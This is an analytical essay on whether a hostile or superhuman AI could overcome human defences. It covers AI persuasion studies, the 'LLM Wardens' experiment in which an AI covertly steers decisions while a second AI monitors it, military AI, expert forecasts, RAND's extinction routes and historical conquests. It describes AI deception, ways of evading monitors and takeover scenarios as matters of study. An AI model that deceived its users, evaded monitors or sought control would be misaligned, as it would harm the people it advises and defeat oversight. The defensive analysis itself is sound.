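In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, with an s of 12.9, the total would level off at 21.5 points. This assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which a one-off experiment cannot test.

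An AI might become less persuasive the more people interact with it. At the start of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice more often than human persuaders' advice, by about 13 points, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, the rate at which they followed its advice fell from 73% to 61%. There was no such drop for human persuaders.

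But someone who has relied on an AI for years, and found it honest, may trust it much more than a quiz taker trusts a stranger. A patient attacker could behave well until an important decision came up, much as the adversary in the investment game repaid its early investors. The eight-week trial did not test this either, because its chatbot pressed a single political issue and was instructed to be discreet.

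### A second AI as adviser

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence like Buterin's weaker AI adviser on 120 people. Each person made four decisions with the help of an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and whether to let a coding assistant read private files. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to bring about a bad decision. For some participants, a second AI, called a warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings, but it could not block anything.

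The researchers also ran thousands of simulations in which AI models played the targets, so that they could vary the warden's ability.

| Target | Warden | How often the hostile AI got its way |
|---|---|---|
| People | None | 65.4% |
| People | Weaker than the hostile AI | 30.4% |
| AI models | None | 34.7% |
| AI models | No more capable than the target | 13.5% |
| AI models | Between the target and the hostile AI | 12.8% |
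| AI models | As capable as the hostile AI | 10.8% |

A weak warden gave most of the protection that a strong one did. Noticing that someone is pushing a particular option may be easier than pushing it well, and people need only a hint to become careful. Some people would presumably have chosen badly without any pressure, so not all of the 65.4% can be attributed to the hostile AI. The warden helped less with hiring than with the other decisions, perhaps because honest advisers also argue about the strengths of candidates.

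The warden's main drawback is false alarms. When the first AI was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take that AI's good advice. If 10 in every 1,000 conversations involved a hostile AI, then at the rates in the human experiment, a warden would prevent about 3 or 4 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. Using a warden could be worthwhile for large payments, where one fraud does far more harm than a delay, but it would be a nuisance in everyday conversations. The real harm from false alarms may be smaller, because people who refused the honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it specific files instead.

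The experiment used ready-made models, and the hostile AI had not trained against the warden. An attacker who can practise against a popular warden may find what it misses, as happened with KataGo in Go. The simulated targets may be a poor guide, since no single model's decisions matched people's well. A warden also has access only to the conversation, so it may fail to detect that a polite, reasonable request comes from someone using a false name.

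Simple warnings may protect people less than advance training does. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, yet many still followed bad advice. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people correctly identified GPT-4 about three times out of four, but it persuaded them anyway. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, who found that a short lesson about AI helped protect people from political persuasion.

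### When one person's decision is enough

Average shifts in opinion matter most in elections, where one percentage point can decide a close result. An attacker who wants money, a password or access to a laboratory needs only a few people to make a particular decision. The average can hide how easy some people are to persuade. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's advice 10% of the time and others every time.

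Fraudsters already look for such people. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. That year the FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from business e-mail compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier. That total includes frauds with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI has added to the losses.

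Suppose an attacker approaches 200 employees who can each approve a payment, and has a 2% chance of deceiving each of them. If the attempts are independent and nobody raises the alarm, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. If a second person must confirm each payment, and the attacker also has a 2% chance of deceiving that person, the overall chance falls to about 8%.

The second check works best through a separate channel, such as a call to a number the company already has on file. The attacker then has to control that channel too, and being more persuasive in the original conversation does not help them do so. But an attacker can talk an employee into skipping the call if the system allows it, so the payment system should block the payment until the second person has confirmed it.

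Researchers know much less about these decisions than about political opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work focused mainly on public policy and on people in the United States and Britain. Bank staff and laboratory managers have training and procedures that paid volunteers in experiments lack, but they also get tired, answer to impatient bosses and face attackers who may threaten or bribe them.

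## Weapons and military command: trials, war games and wartime data

An attacker with enough weapons does not have to persuade anybody. AI could increase military force by controlling each weapon better, planning operations better or helping to build more weapons. The evidence is strongest for control, because air forces have flown AI against human pilots. The war in Ukraine shows how much the number of weapons matters and how quickly each side adapts to the other. Evidence about planning comes mostly from war games and is much weaker.

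### Dogfights against human pilots

In August 2020 DARPA matched an AI called Falco against an experienced F-16 instructor in simulated close-range dogfights. Falco won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). An AI only as good as the pilot would win all five fights about 3% of the time.

The conditions suited the AI. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explains that Falco had perfect information about both aircraft. It only had to keep its nose pointed within a narrow cone and did not have to decide when to fire. It also flew closer and shot from angles that training rules forbid, so the pilot's safe habits worked against him. The pilot had advantages too, since he did not have to endure the forces of real turns and could change tactics between fights, while Falco could not learn.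 Quick reactions don't seem to explain the win, because Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, and its developer thought many of the AIs it beat did so about 50 times a second.

Real flights followed in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, with the two jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the safety pilots on board never had to take over. Officials said the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe. They declined to say how often the AI won, so the only published score against a human pilot comes from the simulator.

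Since then the tests have moved closer to combat. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the X-62A intercepted a T-38 trainer 27 times in April 2026 using live data from its own infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. In July, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an uncrewed American fighter had fired a real air-to-air missile. Most modern air combat happens beyond visual range, where pilots lack the perfect information Falco had. They depend on uncertain sensor readings and have to work out what several opponents are doing. In 2022 AI agents flew such engagements only against a simulated adversary, according to the US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL. DARPA (2026) still says that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI would perform there.

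### Who steers a drone

Many drones contain little AI, although people often treat drone warfare as AI warfare. A preprogrammed drone flies to fixed coordinates. A remotely piloted one sends video to a person who steers it. With guided autonomy, a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself there, which still works if the enemy jams the radio link.

The main long-range drone in Ukraine is the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. It has moved from preprogrammed flight towards remote piloting. Engineers first taped a mobile-phone modem to one in 2023, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. By early 2026 the drones were relaying signals to one another, so that operators in Russia could watch live video and redirect them in flight. Ukraine's interceptor drones have more autonomy. An operator launches one towards an incoming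 Geran, and the interceptor's onboard computer guides it through the last stage, so the operator needs less skill, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026).

Power limits how much computing a small drone can do on board. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that a drone carrying a top data-centre chip and a spare battery could run the chip for only about ten seconds. Most drones therefore rely on a ground station for heavier analysis.

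### Interception rates over Ukraine

The record from Ukraine covers thousands of attacks a month, far more than any trial. The table gives the share of long-range drones that Ukraine reported stopping.

| Period | Propeller-driven drones | Jet-powered drones |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 77% | Very few in use |
| May 2024 | 97% | Very few in use |
| Late September 2026 | | 55% |
| October 2026 | 89% | 66% |
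| One week in late November 2026 | 91% | 77% |

The 2024 figures come from CSIS. The later ones come from *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Nearly all of these figures rest on Ukrainian military reports, and Ukraine has an interest in looking successful.

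Drones can do a lot of damage even when the interception rate is high. When the rate falls from 89% to 66%, the share that gets through triples, from 11% to 34%. In October Russia launched 6,473 drones and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, which left about 1,600. The published percentages imply that roughly 3,900 of the drones launched were jets, and that jets made up more than four-fifths of those that survived. Some of the survivors will have missed or crashed. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia was willing to lose more than 75% of its drones to wear down the defences.

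Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. Ukraine intercepted only 8% of them from September to November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). This weakness has little to do with AI. These missiles are very fast, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) says the country needs more weapons that can hit them.

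### What an interception costs

A propeller-driven Shahed drone costs Russia as little as $35,000, and a Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs over $3 million, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). At those prices, the defender spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. An interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and succeeds more than 60% of the time. Including misses, each successful interception costs at most about $5,000 to $8,300, less than a quarter of the Shahed's price. Replacing the missile with a drone reversed the offence-defence cost balance without making the defence more reliable.

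Jet engines have changed the cost balance again. Meduza reports that the new drones fly about twice as fast or more but cost several times as much to make. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reports an estimate by a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army that downing one costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. Whether jets pay off for Russia therefore depends on how many of them Ukraine can stop with cheap interceptors. These figures leave out radars, crews and the damage the drone would have done, and a $3 million missile is well worth its price if it saves a power station.

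### How long an advantage lasts

Militaries can make small changes to a drone within weeks or months. CSIS describes how Ukraine jams satellite navigation and Russia keeps adding antenna elements to cancel the jamming. Russia was using a Chinese-made antenna with eight elements in a circle by January 2025 and one with 16 by March, and another layout appeared about three months later.

A new aircraft takes longer. Iranian-made jet drones appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, and a year later Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production line. But the old airframe was too weak for the higher speeds, so engineers had to redesign it. Russia began using jet drones on a large scale only in the summer of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, just after Ukraine's interceptors had gained an advantage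 over the older type.

Ukraine's spring advantage lasted only a few months, and Russia's new advantage began to shrink within about three. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jets, although some had been flying for two years. As with many unpatched software flaws, the defenders knew about the weakness long before they fixed it. An AI that designed a better interceptor within hours would have helped Ukraine only if someone had then ordered it, tested it and built thousands.

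### Whether drones favour the attacker

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, used radar engineering to test the common belief that drones favour attackers. Attackers can get past air defences by avoiding detection or by overwhelming them. The study found that being small, slow and low-flying protected drones from detection less than people assumed. A drone's small size only slightly shortens the range at which radar can detect it, operators can change the filters that make radars ignore slow objects, and a radar on a mast or an aircraft can see low-flying drones. They concluded that existing drones gave attackers no systematic advantage against a country with modern, connected air defences, and warned against comparing future drones with current defences.

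The study covers only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off. A propeller-driven Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, and the small drones used near the front weigh far less. Ukraine's experience is consistent with the study's finding on avoidance, since defenders shoot down most incoming drones. It also shows that an attacker can lose most of its drones and still do damage if it sends enough of them, which is harder with large, expensive aircraft.

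In ground combat, cheap drones make it dangerous for either side to gather its forces in one place. Davis argues that it is therefore misleading to ask whether drones favour offence or defence, because an army has to concentrate its forces both to take ground and to hold it. A superhuman attacker would have the same problem when it tried to occupy a city.

### Better weapons, better plans and more of both

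Davis uses two old models of combat that help to separate quality from quantity. In Lanchester's square law, each side destroys the other at a rate that depends on how many weapons it has and how effective each one is. The sides are evenly matched when

α × A² = β × B²

where A and B are the numbers of weapons, and α and β are their effectiveness. Suppose AI makes each of the attacker's 100 drones twice as effective. The defender can cancel this with 141 ordinary drones, because numbers count twice over. More drones do more damage, and they also spread out the enemy's fire.

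The law assumes continuous fire in which every weapon can reach every opponent. Missiles and drones arrive in bursts, and the defender can shoot some of them down. For these Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, proposed

ships lost = (a × A − d × B) / h

where a is the number of accurate missiles from each attacking ship, d is the number that each defending ship can stop, and h is the number of hits needed to sink one. With ten ships on each side and a = 4, d = 3 and h = 2, the defender loses five ships. If better aim raises a to 5, it loses all ten. If better defences raise d to 4 instead, it loses none. Near such a threshold, a modest improvement from AI could decide a battle.

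Planning can matter as much as numbers in a short war. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 with fewer tanks than its opponents, partly by attacking where they did not expect it. Production matters more the longer a war lasts. Ukraine can afford about four million drones a year, and one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 a month, according to Davis. Russia had plans for jet drones well before it had many, and its producers still depend on Chinese engines and raw materials. Moscow reportedly plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, Zoria writes.

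An AI acting on its own aims would start without factories, mines or power stations. It could try to use money or deception to get people to run them, but large orders for engines and explosives are hard to hide. Its data centres would also need steady electricity and could not move. Taking over existing weapons would avoid most of these limits, which makes their software an especially valuable target.

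### War games

In a war game, people or AI models play the two sides, and somebody works out the consequences of their decisions. The examples below show how much the result depends on how those consequences are worked out.

| Game | Players | How the game decided outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge, US military, 2002 | American forces against a retired general, Paul Van Riper | Computer models, live exercises and controllers who could overrule them | Van Riper "sank" 16 ships; the controllers refloated them and limited what he could do |
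| *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian and colleagues, 2023 | Experts playing China, the United States and its allies, 24 times | Published rules based on past battles and weapons data | China usually failed to take Taiwan, with heavy losses on all sides |
| *Escalation Risks from Language Models*, Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Eight imaginary countries run by copies of one AI model | Another AI model described the consequences | All five models tested tended to escalate, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons |

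Only the last of these had AI players, and its models are now very old. It tested what the models chose to do, not whether they could outplay a human staff. In the Taiwan games, the American side typically ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week, which better planning could delay but not prevent.

Referees' rulings are also a poor guide to what superhuman attackers could do. If the player in the AI's role announces a plan that no general has tried, the referee has to decide whether it works, which is the point in dispute. The ruling will depend on whether the referee thinks intelligence can overcome most obstacles. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. These can reveal decisions that nobody had considered, such as who may shut down a data centre, but how often the AI wins is weak evidence of its real chances. Fixed rules reduce the problem because other people can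 check and replay the game, although somebody still has to choose the rules.

### Finding every submarine

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest military defence for an attacker to defeat. A country that can strike back after losing its cities gives an enemy a strong reason not to attack. To remove that threat, the attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly every surviving weapon at about the same time, or stop the order to use them. The defender therefore needs only one means of retaliation to survive, whereas in most other kinds of defence it has to block every route of attack.

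Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each submarine at sea.

| Submarines at sea | All destroyed, 90% chance for each | All destroyed, 99% chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% |

An attacker with a 99% chance against each of eight submarines would still miss at least one about one time in thirteen. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads. Britain has less margin because it normally keeps only one missile submarine on patrol. A shared weakness, such as a stolen list of patrol routes, could expose all the submarines at once.

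Light and radar penetrate only a short way into seawater, so searchers find submarines mostly by listening. In open water the strength of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor that can detect a signal ten times weaker has about 3.2 times the range and covers ten times the area. If one sensor can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, covering 5 million square kilometres of ocean takes about 16,000 sensors. AI that made each sensor ten times as sensitive would cut this to 1,600, but someone would still have to build, place and power them. Making the submarine ten times quieter would cancel the gain. Real oceans bend sound and are full of other noise, so actual ranges vary enormously.

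Mobile launchers on land are easier to see but can move while a missile is on its way. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the attacker can update its missile's aim five minutes before impact, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. AI could help the attacker a lot by picking out the right truck from many satellite images. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Defenders can use tunnels, decoys and bad weather, and they can also use AI, for instance to plan when to move.

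An attacker who cut the command links would not need to find the weapons, but governments have prepared for that. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe, with instructions to follow if the government no longer exists, and hackers cannot alter it. An attacker also cannot rehearse against a nuclear force as KataGo's opponents in Go could, practising against it thousands of times. The attack has to work on the first attempt, against backups the attacker may not know about.

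These obstacles protect against an attacker who wants to survive and whom the victim can identify. They do much less against one who tries to trick two nuclear powers into fighting each other, because that attacker doesn't need to disarm either of them. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. A clever attacker faking such a warning would include the evidence that an officer like Petrov expected to see.

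### Time for a person to decide

Petrov had minutes to decide. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive and the military needs ten minutes to confirm the warning, its leaders have less than 20 left to choose and transmit a response. In conventional war, the pressure comes more from the number of decisions. An officer who takes two minutes to check a target can review 30 an hour. If AI proposes 300 an hour, the officer must leave 270 waiting or spend only 12 seconds on each. A side that keeps careful human checks may then lose to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to let approval become a formality.

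An agreement between rivals could ease that pressure. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

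The wording seems to allow an interceptor drone that steers itself, and probably much more, depending on what counts as "major". It also does not specify how much time the person must have or what information they must see, so an officer who approves 300 targets in an hour would still be involved in every decision. The promise would also be hard to check, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to find out whether a person or a program chose a target.

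## Expert forecasts and the historical record

Trials and wars show how attackers fare in one domain at a time. To compare domains, researchers ask experts, who can combine laboratory results and incident records with their own experience. But no expert has faced a superhuman attacker, so their answers depend partly on guesses about which lessons will still apply. History is another check, since people have often fought opponents with far better weapons, though never ones far more intelligent than themselves.

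### Judgements about software and biology

Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts, do not rank the domains. They consider it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, and think the answer depends partly on who gets access to models and which research governments fund. In biology, they say AI adds a risk of uncertain size, because anyone who wants a weapon must still obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures, but they do not judge whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

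Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arguing that AI is "often offense dominant". They support this claim with examples rather than measurements. A pathogen copies itself while defenders are still developing a cure. Operators of power and water systems may leave software flaws unpatched for years because the system cannot stop running, its maker has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. But they consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient, so their claim applies more to pathogens and ageing infrastructure than to software in general.

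The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain first, because AI speeds up their work more easily than repairs to live systems, the difficulty that Dave Chismon described. In the more distant future, defenders could gain more, since they can see inside their own networks and use AI to check and repair them continuously. The National Academies compare the present to the late 1990s, when organisations connected computers to the internet faster than they secured them. Safer programming, reporting rules and cyber insurance developed after major break-ins, so the precedent is encouraging for attacks that a society can recover from, but not for a pandemic.

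A ranking of domains helps defenders decide where to spend first. The ranking matters less if an attacker can win outright through one domain, because strong defences in the others would not help. The law also treats the two sides differently. A hostile AI could steal money and take over other people's computers, while a defender's AI would need permission to enter a network. But the defender can expect police help, public money and cooperation from network owners.

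### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI.

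| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with closed model weights, better safeguards against misuse and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The reassuring 0.4% forecast also assumes that leading models are closed, but capable open-weight models already exist.

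Some months after o3's success, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. This was a slightly broader event than the one in the earlier forecast, but their median estimate was still 0.3%. If the 1.5% forecast were right, it should have been much higher. The two panels differed, so this is not a strict test, but people may be more alarmed by a hypothetical AI than by the same ability in an AI they already use.

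The respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When they learned that AI had not increased the number of novices who finished the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Based on their answers, it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

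Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of that trial. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 40%, compared with 16% from superforecasters and an actual result of 5.2%. The groups were small enough that the gap between them could be due to chance, but there was no sign that knowing the subject helped.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model of lone attackers. It assumes that AI increases the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an average of 12,000 deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The increase is similar in size to the survey's, but the model also uses expert opinion, so it does not independently confirm the survey's result.

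### Forecasts of other harm

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a broader survey from the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026, asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave such an event, if it happened at all, an even chance of happening by 2035.

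Respondents most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking applies to a fairly low threshold of harm. A faulty control system could easily kill 50 people, but a pathogen is a more plausible way to kill a tenth of humanity.

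The median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on that scale by 2100 depended on how fast AI progresses. The estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

The median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI progresses rapidly. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled in three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and at that rate would pass $80 billion in 2031. The median forecast for that year was $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The experts may expect defences to improve, or they may be underestimating AI again, as the biologists did.

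### How much agreement is worth

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another, but they still disagreed. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, while the median biological-risk expert put it at 1%.

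Results so far do not show which group's forecasts are more reliable. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that might have been weak evidence for trusting its forecasts about 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats whether short-term accuracy predicts later accuracy as an open question.

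Where experts do agree, they may be making the same mistake. Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only if the errors are partly independent. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 46 is worth about two independent experts, and with a correlation of 0.1 it is worth about eight. Nobody has measured ρ for these panels, but most members of the 2025 panel were wrong about the virology test in the same direction. Agreement can also come from copying. In the follow-up by Parry and colleagues, estimates moved closer together after respondents had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

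Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence about things they have seen many times, such as how long a clinical trial takes or how slowly a hospital installs updates, than about what an attacker smarter than all of them might find.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, tested a hypothesis instead of estimating probabilities. The hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a disaster that left a few thousand people alive, because the survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

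| Route | Conclusion | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would probably leave survivors, even if all 12,000 or more warheads exploded | People are too widely spread, and the fallout could not cover all farmland |
| Pathogens | Plausible | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary climate change | Would leave survivors | People could move, even to the poles |
| Mass release of much stronger greenhouse gases | Possible | Industrial production that inspectors would have to miss |

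The standard is strict. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls the greenhouse-gas route "a true extinction threat" but finds it unclear what AI would contribute. Vermeer adds that the AI would need four things on any route: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. Each requirement gives defenders a chance to stop it.

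Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI could take control first, then have unlimited time to cause extinction and order some people to kill others. This is a strong objection to treating the RAND study as reassurance, because defenders would already have lost before the AI attempted extinction. The study also covers only the routes to extinction that its researchers could describe, so it cannot rule out the unforeseeable attacks that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

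### Whether technology has shifted the balance before

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the economics blogger Tabarrok (2023) argues from history that people should expect less upheaval. Tabarrok points to three fields in which technology improved enormously without giving attackers a lasting advantage.

| Field | Change in technology | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Computing power became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s | Attacks continue, but no country has a decisive advantage |
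| Biology | Reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper | No noticeable change in the number or harm of biological attacks |
| War | Airstrikes and tanks replaced swords and horses | No long-run trend in deaths per person from 1400 to 2013 |

Tabarrok suggests that the balance between offence and defence stays stable because attackers must also defend themselves. Hackers need good security, and invaders have to hold the territory they take. A follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders respond to new threats. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any defence that cost less than losing its carriers.

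However, damage can stay level even as the balance shifts towards attackers, if attacks become cheaper and defenders spend more to stop them. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold. He attributes this to the economy growing and moving online, but it could also mean that defence became harder. The biological evidence is weaker still, because cheap DNA sequencing does little to help someone grow a virus.

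Critics also object to the choice of cases. In the comments on the essay, Ben Stewart lists technologies that clearly helped one side: castles helped defenders until cannons could breach them, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, argues that deaths are the wrong measure, since a strong defence can increase them by prolonging a war. Territory may be a better measure, and four countries now control about 30% of the world's land.

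Cullen's most important point is that an attacker may need only a brief advantage, because a people that loses its independence gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. Cullen also argued that the worst wars were becoming deadlier, but largely dropped that claim after seeing a statistical analysis by Vasco Grilo.

Tabarrok's explanation also fits an AI attacker poorly. Human enemies have similar minds and can copy each other's inventions, so each has to fear that its new weapons will be used against it. Cullen notes that an AI might poison the air without endangering itself, or use methods that people could not understand well enough to copy. Another commenter, Wei Dai, adds that someone who wants to destroy the world has nothing to defend.

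Past peace is also weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. No one has deliberately caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people in the 80 years since the Second World War. If the chance had been p each year, the probability of such a quiet period would be (1 − p)^80. That is 89% for an annual risk of 0.15% and 45% for a risk of 1%, so the record barely helps us distinguish GovAI's estimate without AI from its estimate with AI. The writer gwern makes a similar point about extreme nuclear weapons. Physicists think bombs far larger than any yet built are possible, but fewer than ten countries have been able to consider building them, and none had a sensible use for them.

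### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with sole control of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, and better weapons only partly explain either victory.

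| Factor | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, from 1532 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Steel, horses and guns won open battles, and ships later controlled the lake around the capital | Steel and horses helped a tiny force capture the ruler |
| Allies | Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies joined the final siege | Peoples whom the Incas had conquered fought for Spain |
| Disease | Smallpox killed many defenders and the emperor before the siege | An epidemic, probably smallpox, may have killed an earlier ruler and set off a civil war |
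| Skill | Cortés used interpreters to exploit local hatreds | Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized a ruler; Atahualpa apparently did not |

In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them, so superior weapons alone were not enough. The survivors took refuge with their allies in Tlaxcala. About 900 Spaniards took part in the siege of the city the next year. If they had 50,000 allies, a cautious estimate, Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army. Allies also carried the parts of 13 ships over the mountains to the lake.

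These factors strengthened one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the victory. Tlaxcala joined the Spaniards partly because it had seen them fight. Smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, but many Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. That immunity resembles Cullen's example of an AI that poisons the air but does not need to breathe it.

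The Mapuche of southern Chile faced similar weapons and held out. Their leader Lautaro had learned about horses as the Spanish governor's servant, and under him they killed the governor in 1553. They later built their own cavalry. They also had no single ruler for the Spaniards to capture. In an uprising that began in 1598, they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River, and most of their territory stayed independent until the nineteenth century.

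These cases suggest that a hostile AI would gain a great deal from quarrels among people, and that a society is harder to conquer if it has no single centre to seize. They are a poor guide to conflict with a more intelligent opponent, because the Spaniards were no cleverer than the people they fought. The Mapuche also had decades to master the horse, a Spanish advantage they could see and copy.
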